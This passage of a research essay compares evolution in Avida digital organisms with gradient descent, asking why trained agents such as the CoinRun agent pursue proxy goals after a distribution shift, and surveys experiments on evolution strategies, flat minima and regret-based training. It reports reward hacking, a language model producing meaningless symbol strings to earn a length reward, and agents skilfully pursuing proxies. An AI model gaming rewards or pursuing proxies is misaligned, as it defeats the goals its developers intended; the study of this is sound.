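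Selection has the opposite weakness. It cannot favour a rule that no organism yet follows, as in the populations that earned a bonus only for EQU. Gradient descent can adjust weights in a direction without existing variation, as long as the slope in that direction is not zero. In reinforcement learning, the agent must also try informative actions, since it learns from their results.

### Chance in small populations

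The selection column in the table assumes a population large enough for chance effects to average out. Selection usually determines what happens to a common rule when population size multiplied by selective advantage is far above 1, while random drift does when the product is below 1. In the example, the goal rule's advantage is 10 ÷ 9.8 − 1, or about 0.02. The product is therefore about 73 for the 3,600 organisms of the Avida experiment and about 0.4 for a population of 20.

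For a well-mixed population with separate generations, population genetics gives an approximate formula for the chance that a rule with starting share p and advantage s eventually takes over a population of size N:

P(takeover) = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

If half of the 20 organisms start with the goal rule, the proxy still wins about 40% of the time, even though it earns less. In a population of 3,600, the goal rule almost certainly wins if it starts in half the organisms, but it dies out about 23% of the time if it starts in only 1% of them (36 organisms). These figures are illustrations too, since Avida's organisms compete with neighbours on a grid and mutation can bring a lost rule back.

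Gradient descent is also subject to chance. It usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, and if 2% of levels have displaced coins, a batch of 32 levels has about a 52% chance of containing none. But a batch without displaced coins only delays learning from them, whereas a population can lose the goal rule entirely. Proxies found in small evolved populations may therefore result from drift rather than selection. Many separate runs would reveal this, because drift should produce different proxies in different runs, while a real bias should favour the same one.

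### What happens after the change

A population can contain organisms that follow different rules, and it can keep evolving after its world changes. Suppose 1% of organisms still seek the coin when displaced coins become the norm, and they leave twice as many offspring as the rest. The ratio of coin-seekers to other organisms then doubles each generation, so coin-seekers become the majority within seven generations. Researchers usually test a trained network with fixed weights, so if it follows the goal 1% of the time at the start of testing, it will still do so after a million levels.

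This difference comes from the test as much as from the update rule, since an experimenter can stop a population from evolving and a developer can resume training a network. Comparing a population that is still evolving with a network that is no longer being trained would make evolution look better than gradient descent at correcting wrong goals, because only the population could still change.

A population also loses its alternatives over time. Let p be the share of the population that follows the goal rule. While the goal and the proxy give equal fitness, and unless mutation replenishes the variation, drift halves the expected value of p(1 − p) about every 2,500 generations in a population of 3,600 and about every 14 in a population of 20. If following the goal rule reduces fitness, selection removes it sooner. A population that has gone a long time without situations that distinguish the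 goal from the proxy may therefore have few more alternatives than a single network has.

### Features that are quick to learn

Gradient descent can also neglect one useful feature because it has learned another first. Researchers call this gradient starvation. Take a network that answers yes or no, using two features that both point to the right answer in every training example. Let its confidence in the right answer be z = 3a + b, where a and b are weights that start at zero and the first feature gives a signal three times as strong. The usual loss for such a task, ln(1 + e^(−z)), makes the weights grow at the rates

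a: 3 ÷ (1 + e^z)

b: 1 ÷ (1 + e^z).

The strong feature gets a weight three times as large and a signal three times as strong, so it supplies nine tenths of the confidence. When z reaches 5, the strong feature has contributed 4.5 and the weak one 0.5, and both weights are growing at about one seventy-fifth of their initial rate. If the features later disagree and the strong one is the proxy, the network follows the proxy with a confidence of 4, or a probability of 98%. The weak feature could have solved the task alone, but little gradient remained to increase its weight.

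Selection can also weaken once almost every organism answers correctly, because their fitness then hardly differs. Under both methods, therefore, a rule that is established early can block others, but what gets a rule established early can differ. In the network, the strength of the feature mattered. If fitness depends only on the number of right answers, an organism that uses the weak feature does as well as one that uses the strong feature, and the first to spread may be the one that needs fewer mutations. Gradient descent could therefore favour a strong feature that takes many instructions to read, when evolution would not. Both methods may favour easy proxies, even though different proxies are easy for each.

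Organisms that learn during life are also under selection to learn quickly. Grimmer models young birds that must learn to recognize predators, where every failure carries a chance ε of death. Survival therefore depends on how many mistakes a bird makes while learning, as well as on its final skill. Suppose, for illustration, that a bird makes 10 mistakes while learning a proxy and 50 while learning the real signs of a predator. With ε = 0.01, 90% of birds learning the proxy survive childhood, compared with 61% of those learning the real signs. Selection could favour birds born with a tendency to learn the proxy, even if the real signs would serve adults slightly better.

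### One network, two methods

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a Princeton preprint that eLife published with its reviews, offers some evidence on how far the two methods agree. It compares networks trained by gradient descent, by a genetic algorithm that copied and mutated the best performers, and by a combination called evolutionary conditioning. In the combined method, each network learned by gradient descent and was then scored. The best networks became parents, but their offspring inherited the weights their parents had before learning, plus random noise.

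One task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Gradient descent and the genetic algorithm both produced networks that always lasted the full 1,000. The experimenters then presented the networks with 10,000 randomly chosen situations. Networks trained by different methods usually agreed on whether to push left or right, though slightly less often than networks trained by the same method, and the two groups' overall distributions of actions differed significantly. Networks that did equally well in training could therefore still behave differently. But many of the random situations may never arise when a skilled network is in control, and the experiment didn't separate a proxy goal from the rewarded one, so the result doesn't show that the networks had different goals.

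In the other task, networks learned which attributes belong to various plants and animals. Whether trained by gradient descent or the genetic algorithm, they learned the broad division between plants and animals before finer ones, such as that between birds and fish. This is modest evidence that both methods share a bias toward learning the most prominent structure in the data first. If a proxy is also the most prominent pattern, both methods might learn it.

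After 2,000 generations of evolutionary conditioning, networks balanced the pole for about 5 steps, no better than untrained ones. But on the plants and animals, 4,000 generations of conditioning cut the later training a network needed from 1,597 passes through the data to 148. The networks also learned to separate broad and narrow categories at the same time instead of in sequence. The study concludes that evolution gives networks a bias toward rapid learning.

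The eLife reviewers questioned how much of this was due to selection. One asked for a control without selection, in which a network goes through repeated cycles of brief training and random noise. Thousands of rounds of noise can make the starting weights larger, and that alone could change how fast and in what order a network learns. The same reviewer thought a single task was an artificial stand-in for the range of problems an animal faces. The other reviewer thought the algorithm was probably a rediscovery of an existing one, ES-MAML, and suspected that the results depended heavily on settings such as the amount of training per generation. This reviewer also suggested that evolution might merely have pushed apart the network's representations of all the items, which would make any later classification easier. The preprint has not changed in response, so its results for the genetic algorithm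 alone are a safer guide here than its claims about evolution and learning combined.

### Evolution strategies on language models

Larger comparisons now exist for language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to adjust all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights. Each step makes 30 variants of the model by adding random noise to its weights, scores them, and moves the original toward the variants that scored well. The variants are then discarded without leaving descendants of their own, so the method cannot preserve a minority rule from one step to the next. It resembles Grimmer's single lineage more than a population in Avida.

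Qiu and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a common gradient-based method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Across seven models, the evolution strategy raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle by an average of 36 percentage points, and GRPO raised it by about 21. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found the two methods within three to four points of each other, and suggests that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the disagreement.

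In a second experiment, which bears more directly on proxies, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model with 7 billion weights only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols if there was no penalty, or only a weak one, for departing from the original model's behaviour. Stronger penalties prevented this. When trained with the evolution strategy, the model never produced nonsense, even without such a penalty, and earned a similar reward.

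The paper describes the nonsense output as reward hacking. It is not goal misgeneralization, because it earned the reward. But the experiment also shows that the two methods differed in which of two equally rewarded solutions they reached. A short correct answer and an equally short string of symbols earned the same reward. GRPO sometimes ended up with the symbols, and the other method did not.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a hacked solution is often fragile. The evolution strategy favours weights whose noisy variants also score well, while GRPO can reinforce a single lucky answer. They say this still needs direct evidence. The comparison covered one reward and one model, with four runs for each setting, so it gives no general reason to expect selection to produce better goals. A proxy such as "run right" may also be robust.

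Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared how an evolution strategy and GRPO change a model's weights. They used each method to train the same 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn. The methods reached comparable accuracy, but the evolution strategy moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far from their starting values as GRPO did. GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with only 2% to 4% for the evolution strategy.

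Random wandering explains nearly all of the extra distance. In directions that make no difference to the task, the evolution strategy has no signal to follow and just accumulates noise. Hoy and colleagues show that the distance should then grow as

distance = √(α² × d × T ÷ N),

where α is the learning rate, d the number of weights, T the number of steps and N the number of variants per step. With α = 0.00075, 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 variants, this gives about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.28, against 1.00 for GRPO.

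This is another form of drift. Where training does not distinguish two behaviours, GRPO mostly leaves the model as it was, while the evolution strategy lets it change at random. Over the four tasks, the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 3.7 points under the evolution strategy and rose by 0.8 under GRPO. Its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points under the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 under GRPO. Hoy and colleagues measured how much training on one task changed answers on the others, as a ratio of the change on the trained task. The ratio averaged 0.53 for the evolution strategy and 0.23 for GRPO, but the three runs varied so much that the size of this difference is uncertain.

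Both methods also started from a pretrained model, so neither had to develop a goal from scratch. None of the three language-model studies appears to have tested what a model pursues when a proxy and the rewarded goal require different behavior.

### A matched experiment

A brief search found no study that trains the same network by both methods and compares the resulting goals after such a shift, though one may exist. The experiment seems feasible. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work that used mutation and selection to evolve networks of up to about 4 million weights, which is enough for an agent in a maze or a simple arcade game.

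Every version should use the same network design, starting weights, levels and reward. A direct contest between gradient descent and a population would change several things at once, so the experiment needs intermediate versions:

| Training method | What it helps to separate |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | The standard case |
| Gradient descent with random noise added to the weights | The effect of wandering from the effect of selection |
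| One network with accepted or rejected mutations | Small mutations from competition within a population |
| Evolution strategy with temporary variants | Averaging over variants from inheritance |
| Population whose best members have descendants | The effect of several rules competing over generations |

The levels could be modeled on CoinRun, with the coin displaced in 0%, 0.5%, 2% or 10% of them. Training should stop when a network reaches a set score on new levels of the same kind, rather than after a set time. Otherwise a network trained by a slow method might appear to have a different goal when it had only learned less. The experimenter should also record how many levels each method needed, since a proxy that disappears with more training is different from one that persists.

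The main test would be like the one for frozen organisms, with the coin placed away from the end of the level. In a population, both the best member and randomly chosen members should take the test, because a minority may follow another rule. A second set of tests could use objects that combine cues in new ways, as Brown and Young did when they related agents' choices to their training histories. Here, the training history would also include the update rule. These tests would show whether selection and gradient descent produce different preferences among cues, even where neither preference counts as a mistake.

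As in that test, each separate run should count as one result. Suppose that 90% of networks trained by gradient descent follow the proxy, compared with 50% of networks from evolved populations. With 20 runs of each, this difference of 40 percentage points would be about three times its standard error, which is fairly convincing. If the figures were 90% and 80%, the difference would be smaller than its standard error, and detecting it reliably would take around 200 runs of each.

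Afterwards the experimenter could unfreeze everything and let each method continue on the changed levels. The number of levels each method needs to recover the rewarded goal would measure how well it corrects a proxy, separately from how readily it learns one.

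## Genome size and what the genome encodes

A matched experiment would train the same network by selection and by gradient descent, but most digital organisms are far smaller than any network in practical use. Critics can base two arguments on genome size, and either could be right even if the other is wrong. The bottleneck argument is that the human genome is too small to specify what a brain will value, so evolution could influence human values only through what people learn during their lives. The crudeness argument is that a digital organism's tiny genome has room only for crude rules, so its proxies are a poor guide to the proxies a large network learns.

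### Storage and use

Each position in an Avida genome holds one of 26 instructions, which takes about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26) to specify. The ancestor in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* had 100 instructions, so its genome could hold at most about 470 bits, the equivalent of about 59 characters of plain text.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take four forms and so holds 2 bits. A neural network of the standard design for games like CoinRun has roughly 600,000 weights, and the CoinRun agent's network was probably about that size. The language models that Qiu and colleagues trained with an evolution strategy had up to 8 billion. If each weight takes 32 bits in the game-playing network and 16 in the language model, the capacities are as follows:

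| System | Parts | Maximum storage |
|---|---|---|
| Avida genome | 100 instructions | 470 bits |
| CoinRun network (estimate) | 600,000 weights | 20 million bits |
| Human genome | 3 billion base pairs | 6 billion bits |
| Language model | 8 billion weights | 130 billion bits |

These figures are upper limits, and the amount of information a system uses can be much lower. Lenski and colleagues replaced the instructions in evolved genomes one at a time with a blank and checked whether the organism could still perform the logic operation EQU. In the 23 genomes that first performed it, the median number of instructions needed was 28, although the genomes were 49 to 356 instructions long. This method can also undercount, because some parts of a genome can stand in for others. For this reason, one genome appeared to need only 17 instructions, fewer than the 19 in the shortest program the experimenters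 could write.

A genome also relies on information stored outside it. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* points out that Avida's instructions perform most of the computation, and that mutation cannot change what each instruction does. The 470 bits do not include the rules that turn an instruction into an action, much as a count of base pairs does not include the chemistry of the cell.

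A count of a network's weights can mislead in the same way. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) suggest in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that a network needs fewer bits if small changes to its weights do not change its behaviour. For instance, a weight that tolerates errors eight times as large needs three fewer bits. They did not measure how many fewer bits a network would need. The language model in the table can store about 280 million times as much information as the Avida genome, but nobody knows the ratio of the information they use.

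### The bottleneck argument

The human genome could store about 300 copies of the CoinRun network, but it is small compared with a large language model or the brain it helps to build. A commenter on *the heritability of human values*, a LessWrong post, contrasts about 25,000 genes with roughly 100 trillion synapses. At that synapse count, the genome has one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The commenter guesses that describing the inborn reward system would take thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult likes would take millions or billions.

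This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because a short set of instructions can build something large, and a genome can make an animal afraid of heights without specifying each synapse separately. *human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, also on LessWrong, therefore relies on a different argument. People learn the concept of death, and the brain cells that come to represent it are probably in different places in different people. To make people fear death, a gene would need a circuit that detects thoughts about death, but there is no fixed place to connect it. Researchers have a similar problem when they try to find the concept of a tree inside a trained network. The post concludes that the genome cannot directly specify many human values.

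*The heritability of human values* disputes this view with evidence from behaviour genetics. But heritability concerns differences between people, and genes can cause such differences without encoding the values themselves. For example, a gene that makes someone more anxious might lead that person to value safety more.

The argument from location is strongest for values that depend on learned concepts. It is weaker for values tied to a sense organ, because the genome also builds the organ and can influence where its signals go. The taste for sweet food, the standard example of evolutionary mismatch, is in the second group, because a child has to learn what ice cream is but does not have to learn to respond to sweetness.

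### Directly encoded organisms

Pope uses a bottleneck of this kind to explain why humans came to pursue goals other than fitness. In this account, selection can shape the inborn reward system, but what each brain learns from it is lost at death. An Avida organism has no gap between what it inherits and what it does, because its genome is the program it runs. Selection favours or removes that program according to its results.

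The same is true of networks that researchers evolve by mutating their weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) uses "genotype" for the complete list of a network's weights. A network evolved this way can be as large as one trained by gradient descent, and its weights have the same function. Both methods make lasting changes to the weights according to how the network behaves. In this respect, directly encoded organisms are closer to trained networks than humans are.

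This answers Pope's objection only for such organisms, and it doesn't show that they misgeneralize. But if an experimenter froze the genomes of some of them, changed their environment and found that they skilfully pursued a proxy, the loss of lifetime learning couldn't explain the result, because these organisms don't learn during their lifetimes. The result would therefore be stronger evidence of a shared cause than the human case, which Pope can explain without one.

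The objection applies again when organisms learn, as Ackley and Littman's did. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (Shvartzman and Ram, 2024) describes an extreme case. Each of its 1,000 organisms inherits 100 bits, which a separate decoding network turns into Python code. The code describes the layers of a neural network and some of its training settings. The organism's network starts with random weights and learns by gradient descent to recognize handwritten digits and to copy genomes. Its accuracy on digits affects how many offspring the organism has, and its copying errors become the offspring's mutations.

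Over 6,000 generations, selection could improve the design of the learner in this population, but every newborn still had to learn to recognize digits from scratch. Pope describes the same arrangement in humans.

The genome could still influence what the networks learned. One of the inherited settings, α, determines how much each task counts in the error that training reduces:

training error = α × digit error + (1 − α) × copying error.

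A few bits can store α, yet its value affects how every weight develops. Inborn human drives may work similarly, by changing the importance of signals that guide learning without specifying what a person will learn. The 100 bits also depend on information in the decoding network, which Shvartzman and Ram had trained on a million examples of source code.

AI development can be made to fit this second arrangement too, because developers often reuse their training code from one model to the next while training new weights from scratch. If the code corresponds to the genome, then gradient descent corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and evolution corresponds to the revision of code over many models. That comparison might help in studying how AI companies change their methods. But goal misgeneralization in CoinRun happened within a single training run, so a directly encoded organism is the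 closer match.

### What a small genome can and cannot represent

The crudeness argument is right that genome size limits the available rules. A single CoinRun image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, takes about 98,000 bits, more than 200 times the capacity of a 100-instruction Avida genome. Such a genome couldn't store even one image for comparison, but it might have room for a rule such as "approach anything yellow". An organism with a small genome might therefore be able to use colour as a proxy, but not a complicated shape.

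Size also affects the cost of the correct rule. Suppose that seeking the coin takes 10 more instructions than running right, and that an error in any of them ruins the rule. In the experiment by Lenski and colleagues, each instruction had a 0.0025 chance of changing during copying, so all 10 would survive intact with probability 0.9975^10, or about 0.975. In the earlier example with 2% displaced coins, coin-seekers earned 10 per level and organisms that ran right earned 9.8. After allowing for copying errors, the comparison is

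goal rule: 10 × 0.975 = 9.75

proxy: 9.8.

The proxy rule outcompetes the goal rule, despite being rewarded less, once the goal rule needs more than about eight extra instructions. Gradient descent doesn't copy weights with random errors, so this disadvantage of longer rules has no direct counterpart there. A more complicated rule may instead be slower to learn.

But a larger network cannot obtain information that its training situations did not contain. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the rewards favor seeking the coin over going right no more for a network with 8 billion weights than for one with 600,000, even if the larger network can represent both rules more accurately.

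Its size could also affect the choice by changing which rule is easier to learn. More capacity does not necessarily favour the better rule. *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* (Frank, 2026) gives the example of a nervous system that might recognize either the exact outline of a rattlesnake and no other snake, or what snakes have in common. A large system has room for many exact outlines, but a small one may have to use something like "avoid long, thin things that move", which would also work for unfamiliar snakes, though it might make the animal flee from a rope.

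The crudeness argument is therefore a good reason not to use an Avida genome to predict which proxies a language model is likely to learn. Many of the features a language model could rely on, such as signs that a user approves of an answer, have no equivalent in Avida. But the argument does not show that large networks avoid goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent misgeneralized even though its network took up tens of thousands of times as much storage as an Avida genome.

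### Survival of the flattest

Selection may also favour short genomes in digital organisms because long ones take more work to copy. In Tierra, small programs reproduced faster than large ones, and some became smaller still by using a neighbour's copying code. But in the Avida experiment, Lenski and colleagues gave organisms energy in proportion to genome length. The ancestor used 189 units of energy to reproduce its 50 instructions, just under four units each. If an added instruction needs about the same amount, the larger energy supply offsets it. Genomes in that experiment tended to grow before EQU appeared. The selection pressure for short genomes thus depends on how the experimenter allocates energy, and so does the disadvantage of carrying extra instructions that check whether EQU is still rewarded.

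Copying errors favor organisms that are robust to mutation. If two organisms reproduce at the same speed, the one whose offspring more often work despite mutations will leave more working descendants. At high mutation rates, a robust organism can even outcompete one that reproduces faster. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. They picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar genomes are close together, so mutations reduce fitness less on a flat hilltop than on a narrow peak.

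Wilke and colleagues demonstrated this in Avida in 2001. They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the most common genome from the low-mutation population replicated more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart from the high-mutation population. When the two genomes in each of these pairs competed, the slower one always won once the mutation rate was high enough. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, which re-examines the experiment, describes the winners as "less fit but very robust".

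*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) sets out a version of the effect for organisms described by a list of continuous numbers, as an evolved network is. Fitness around a peak follows a bell curve with height f₀ and width s. Each birth adds a random change with standard deviation m to each of the d numbers. When m is small compared with s, these assumptions give a long-run growth rate of about

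growth = f₀ × e^(−d × m ÷ 2s).

Take a narrow peak with f₀ = 1.5 and s = 1, and a broad one with f₀ = 1 and s = 3. With d = 10, the rates are:

| Mutation size m | Narrow peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The lower, broader peak wins when mutations are larger. Because d is in the exponent, mutations of the same size penalize a narrow peak more when the genome has more numbers to mutate.

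Wilke and Adami (2003) note that the pressure for robustness can be stronger than the pressure for faster replication, so a population's average fitness can rise while its members replicate more slowly. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* treats robustness as part of fitness. On this view, the slower replicators were fitter at the mutation rates where they won, so they were not pursuing a proxy at the expense of fitness. The effect is not confined to Avida. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* reports that researchers followed up the Avida experiments with viruses that infect bacteria.

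### Flat minima in neural networks

A network's training error can also be pictured as a landscape whose low points, or minima, are where the error is small. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly increase the error. The noise from training on small batches of examples may make it hard for gradient descent to stay at a sharp minimum. Some researchers think this is why trained networks generalize well, but others have found sharp minima that generalize too.

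In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) compare flat minima with flat fitness peaks. They suggest that networks at flat minima use several features to recognize the same thing, so damage to one matters less. They trained networks on eight of the ten handwritten digits, using settings that produce flatter or sharper minima, and then introduced the two missing digits. The flatter networks coped better with corrupted images. They did not generalize better to new data, and although they performed better on the familiar digits, they did not learn the new ones faster. But the settings also differed in batch size and in whether parts of the network were randomly switched off during training, and one of the sharper networks was narrower. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of flatness, and it covers only one simple task.

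Lehman and colleagues compared training methods more directly. They trained networks with about 167,000 weights each to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. They trained ten with an evolution strategy, ten with a genetic algorithm and ten with TRPO, a policy-gradient method. All 30 walked about equally well. The researchers then added random noise to the weights, 1,000 times for each network, and compared the median score with the network's original score.

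The evolution strategy produced the most robust networks, as expected from a method that maximizes the average score of many noisy copies. The gradient-based networks came second, ahead of the genetic algorithm's networks even when those faced only the much smaller changes they had undergone during evolution. Selection with mutation therefore does not guarantee flatter solutions than gradient descent finds. The genetic algorithm's mutations may have been too small, since their standard deviation was about a ninth of that in the evolution strategy.

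This experiment shows that a method that tests randomly altered networks can favour robustness, much as high mutation rates do in Avida. The similarity is only suggestive for ordinary gradient descent, because the noise in gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples, whereas mutations occur regardless of the task. Kucharavy and colleagues also connect flatness with redundancy by analogy.

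None of these experiments tested whether robust systems pursue the rewarded goal. A system can tolerate changes to its weights and still pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Flatness might even make goal misgeneralization more likely than capability failure, if it protects an agent's skills against noise without affecting which goal it pursues. One could test this by adding noise to the weights of CoinRun agents that seek the coin and of agents that run right, and measuring which behaviour breaks down first. If running right consistently withstood more noise, the tendency of training to find flat solutions might help explain why networks learn it.

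The kind of robustness may matter as well. In *Robustness, Evolvability and Phenotypic Complexity*, Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2017) evolved simulated electronic circuits to tell whether a string of five bits contained an even number of 1s. When many parents competed, selection favoured circuits that were robust to mutation, which they achieved by using fewer working parts. Only 57% of these runs solved the task, while all runs solved it under a method with a single parent, where robustness gave no such advantage. The circuits had 400 logic gates available, so lack of space doesn't explain why they became simple.

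The flatter networks of Kucharavy and colleagues, by contrast, used more redundant features. This difference could matter for proxies, because a system that becomes robust by simplifying may rely on one cue, such as the end of the level, while a redundant one may also track the coin. The two systems could be equally flat and equally well rewarded in training, yet they might behave differently when the coin moves.

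## Does a varied training environment prevent both failures?

On the shared-cause view, genome size and robustness may influence which proxy a system acquires, but the proxy persists because it differed from the goal in too few past situations. The view's most specific prediction is therefore that adding such situations should reduce both failures. Researchers have varied the training of neural networks and the environments of digital organisms in ways that bear on this prediction, although the two kinds of experiment were quite different.

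### How many distinguishing levels a network needs

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that displacing 2% of the coins made a large difference, and they tested no smaller share above zero. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines exactly what changes between training and use, then tests much smaller shares in simpler mazes.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that best pursues the proxy also best pursues the rewarded goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that best pursues the proxy falls more than C short of the best achievable reward. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β later, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The risk is greatest when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

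Suppose that the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and that training may stop at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Take a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly, in whichever way costs the most reward. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so

loss in training ≤ α

loss after the shift > β × C.

If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. For example, with α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 1 and C = 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 per level in training and more than 0.5 afterwards. The two-rule model of selection and learning implied that any positive share of distinguishing situations would eventually favour the goal, but a small share may fail in practice because real training stops short of perfection. The result here shows only where training could stop, because it leaves out the biases that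 make some rules easier to learn.

The proposed remedy is to train the policy to minimize its worst-case regret across levels. Regret is the difference between the best achievable reward in a level and the reward the policy earned there. A policy that can tell which level it is in could have zero regret in all of them. If training gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the policy therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, whatever mixture of levels it encounters later. This guarantee holds only if training can reach the distinguishing levels and the reward in them is correct.

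The experimenters trained agents in three kinds of maze, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the total, and also with none and with nothing else. They then tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels. Ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, needed about these shares to produce agents that pursued the rewarded goal:

| Maze | Rewarded goal | Proxy | Share needed |
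|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

With smaller shares of distinguishing levels, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills. The share needed differed by a factor of about ten even among three similar mazes, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold.

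In regret-based training, the agent practises on levels collected by an automated adversary, which picks those where the agent's reward seems to fall furthest short of the best achievable. A simple adversary can only replay levels from the ordinary mixture, while a more flexible one also edits them slightly. In the corner maze, every version of this method worked with 1% distinguishing levels. The flexible adversary worked in all three mazes at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000, if it had the exact value of the best achievable reward.

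The results were worse when the adversary had to estimate the best achievable reward in a level from the highest reward the agent had ever obtained there. In the maze with keys and chests, training with the flexible adversary then did worse than ordinary training. Chests were rare in the distinguishing levels, so the agent seldom earned a high reward there by luck, and the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. If the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the method worked only when the adversary's edits could create some.

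This partly answers the objection that a breeder can favour the right dog only after thinking of the right situation. The adversary can work without information about the proxy, because a large shortfall in reward is enough to show that something is wrong. But someone still has to define a set of possible levels that includes those where the shortfall would appear.

### Organisms that check before they act

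The nearest equivalent in Avida to a varied training environment is one that alternates between rewarding the logic operation NAND and not rewarding it. An organism that computes NAND only when doing so is rewarded can then outcompete one that always computes it. The first organism has phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genome to produce different behaviour in different environments.

In *The Evolutionary Origins of Phenotypic Plasticity*, Lalejini and Ofria alternated between two environments, one that rewarded NAND and penalized another operation, NOT, and one that did the reverse. They adapted the design from a 2007 experiment by Clune, Ofria and Pennock, in which an organism could find out whether an operation was rewarded only by performing it and risking the penalty. Lalejini and Ofria made checking safer by adding an instruction that returns 1 if the operation would have earned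 a bonus, −1 if it would have incurred a penalty and 0 if neither.

Each population started from an ancestor that could only copy itself, grew to at most 3,600 organisms, and evolved for 100,000 updates. An update is the time an average organism takes to execute 30 instructions. In the baseline condition, the environment switched every 100 updates and each copied instruction had a 0.0075 chance of mutating. At the end, Lalejini and Ofria tested the most common genome from each of 50 populations in both environments. They called a genome optimal if it performed only the operation rewarded in each environment.

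| Condition | Plastic, of 50 | Optimal, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31 | 17 |
| Low mutation rate (0.0025) | 38 | 30 |
| High mutation rate (0.0125) | 25 | 11 |
| Switch every 50 updates | 36 | 18 |
| Switch every 200 updates | 16 | 10 |
| No switching, both operations pay | 0 | 0 |

Alternation made plasticity possible but did not guarantee it. In every alternating condition, the organisms' ancestors had spent half their history in each environment, so a lack of distinguishing situations cannot explain the failures. Timing clearly mattered, as plasticity was less than half as common with the longest periods as with the shortest. The mutation rate had only a borderline significant effect, although a high rate might break the machinery for checking.

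In the baseline condition, all 31 lineages that evolved plasticity had performed NAND unconditionally before they performed it conditionally, and 28 had done the same with NOT. Of the 17 that became optimal, 16 had first been imperfectly plastic. The rigid habit was therefore a step toward the flexible one, as expected if an organism must be able to perform a task before it can usefully control when to perform it. In gradient starvation, by contrast, a feature that a network learns early leaves little signal for learning another. Lalejini and Ofria suggest evolving rigid solutions in a fixed environment first and then introducing change gradually.

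The sensing instruction gave these organisms much more help than the CoinRun agent had. It directly indicates whether an operation is beneficial, whereas the agent has to work out from an image where the coin is. The instruction could also become a new proxy. Its output matched the actual consequences throughout evolution, so selection never favoured organisms that would disregard it. If an experimenter made it return 1 for an operation that carried a penalty, an optimal organism would presumably perform that operation.

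### Sensing, compromise and re-evolution

A population can cope with an alternating environment in three ways. Its organisms can sense the current environment and adjust. They can become generalists, with one fixed behaviour that does tolerably well in every environment. Or they can stay specialised to one environment, in which case mutants replace them after each switch.

The rewards in *Adaptive Phenotypic Plasticity Stabilizes Evolution in Fluctuating Environments* (2021) make the differences easy to calculate. Three logic functions paid in environment A and three others in environment B. Performing a function that paid doubled an organism's speed, and performing one that belonged to the other environment halved it. Leaving aside the time the functions take to execute, the speeds are:

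| Behaviour | Speed in A | Speed in B |
|---|---|---|
| Sense, then perform the right three | 8 | 8 |
| Always perform A's three | 8 | 1/8 |
| Always perform all six | 1 | 1 |

Sensing is clearly best here, because no fixed behaviour does well in both environments. If one did, sensing would have no advantage. In Lalejini and Ofria's control condition, both operations were always rewarded, and all 50 populations ended with organisms that performed both unconditionally. A CoinRun agent could also be a generalist, searching every part of a level until it touched the coin. It would collect displaced coins without having learned to head for them.

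In a varied environment, a lineage may re-evolve after each change instead of becoming plastic, which is easy to mistake for a solution. Lalejini and Ofria examined the ancestry of organisms that had not become plastic and found lineages that seemed to switch between always computing NAND and always computing NOT, roughly as the environment changed. They had inspected these histories only by eye and said the idea needed further analysis.

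In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues measured how well a population can prepare for this. They evolved Avida populations for about 30,000 generations, then took the most common genome from each and made every possible change to one or two of its 100 instructions, which gives about 3.1 million mutants per genome. They counted the mutants whose behaviour was perfectly suited to the opposite environment. The median was about 45,800, or 1.5% of the mutants, when the environment had switched about every 30 generations. It was 4,556 when the environment had switched about every 300 generations, and 1 when the environment had always been in state A. Random changes among 64 environments produced no significant increase, so the populations that did show an increase had adapted to a particular recurring change.

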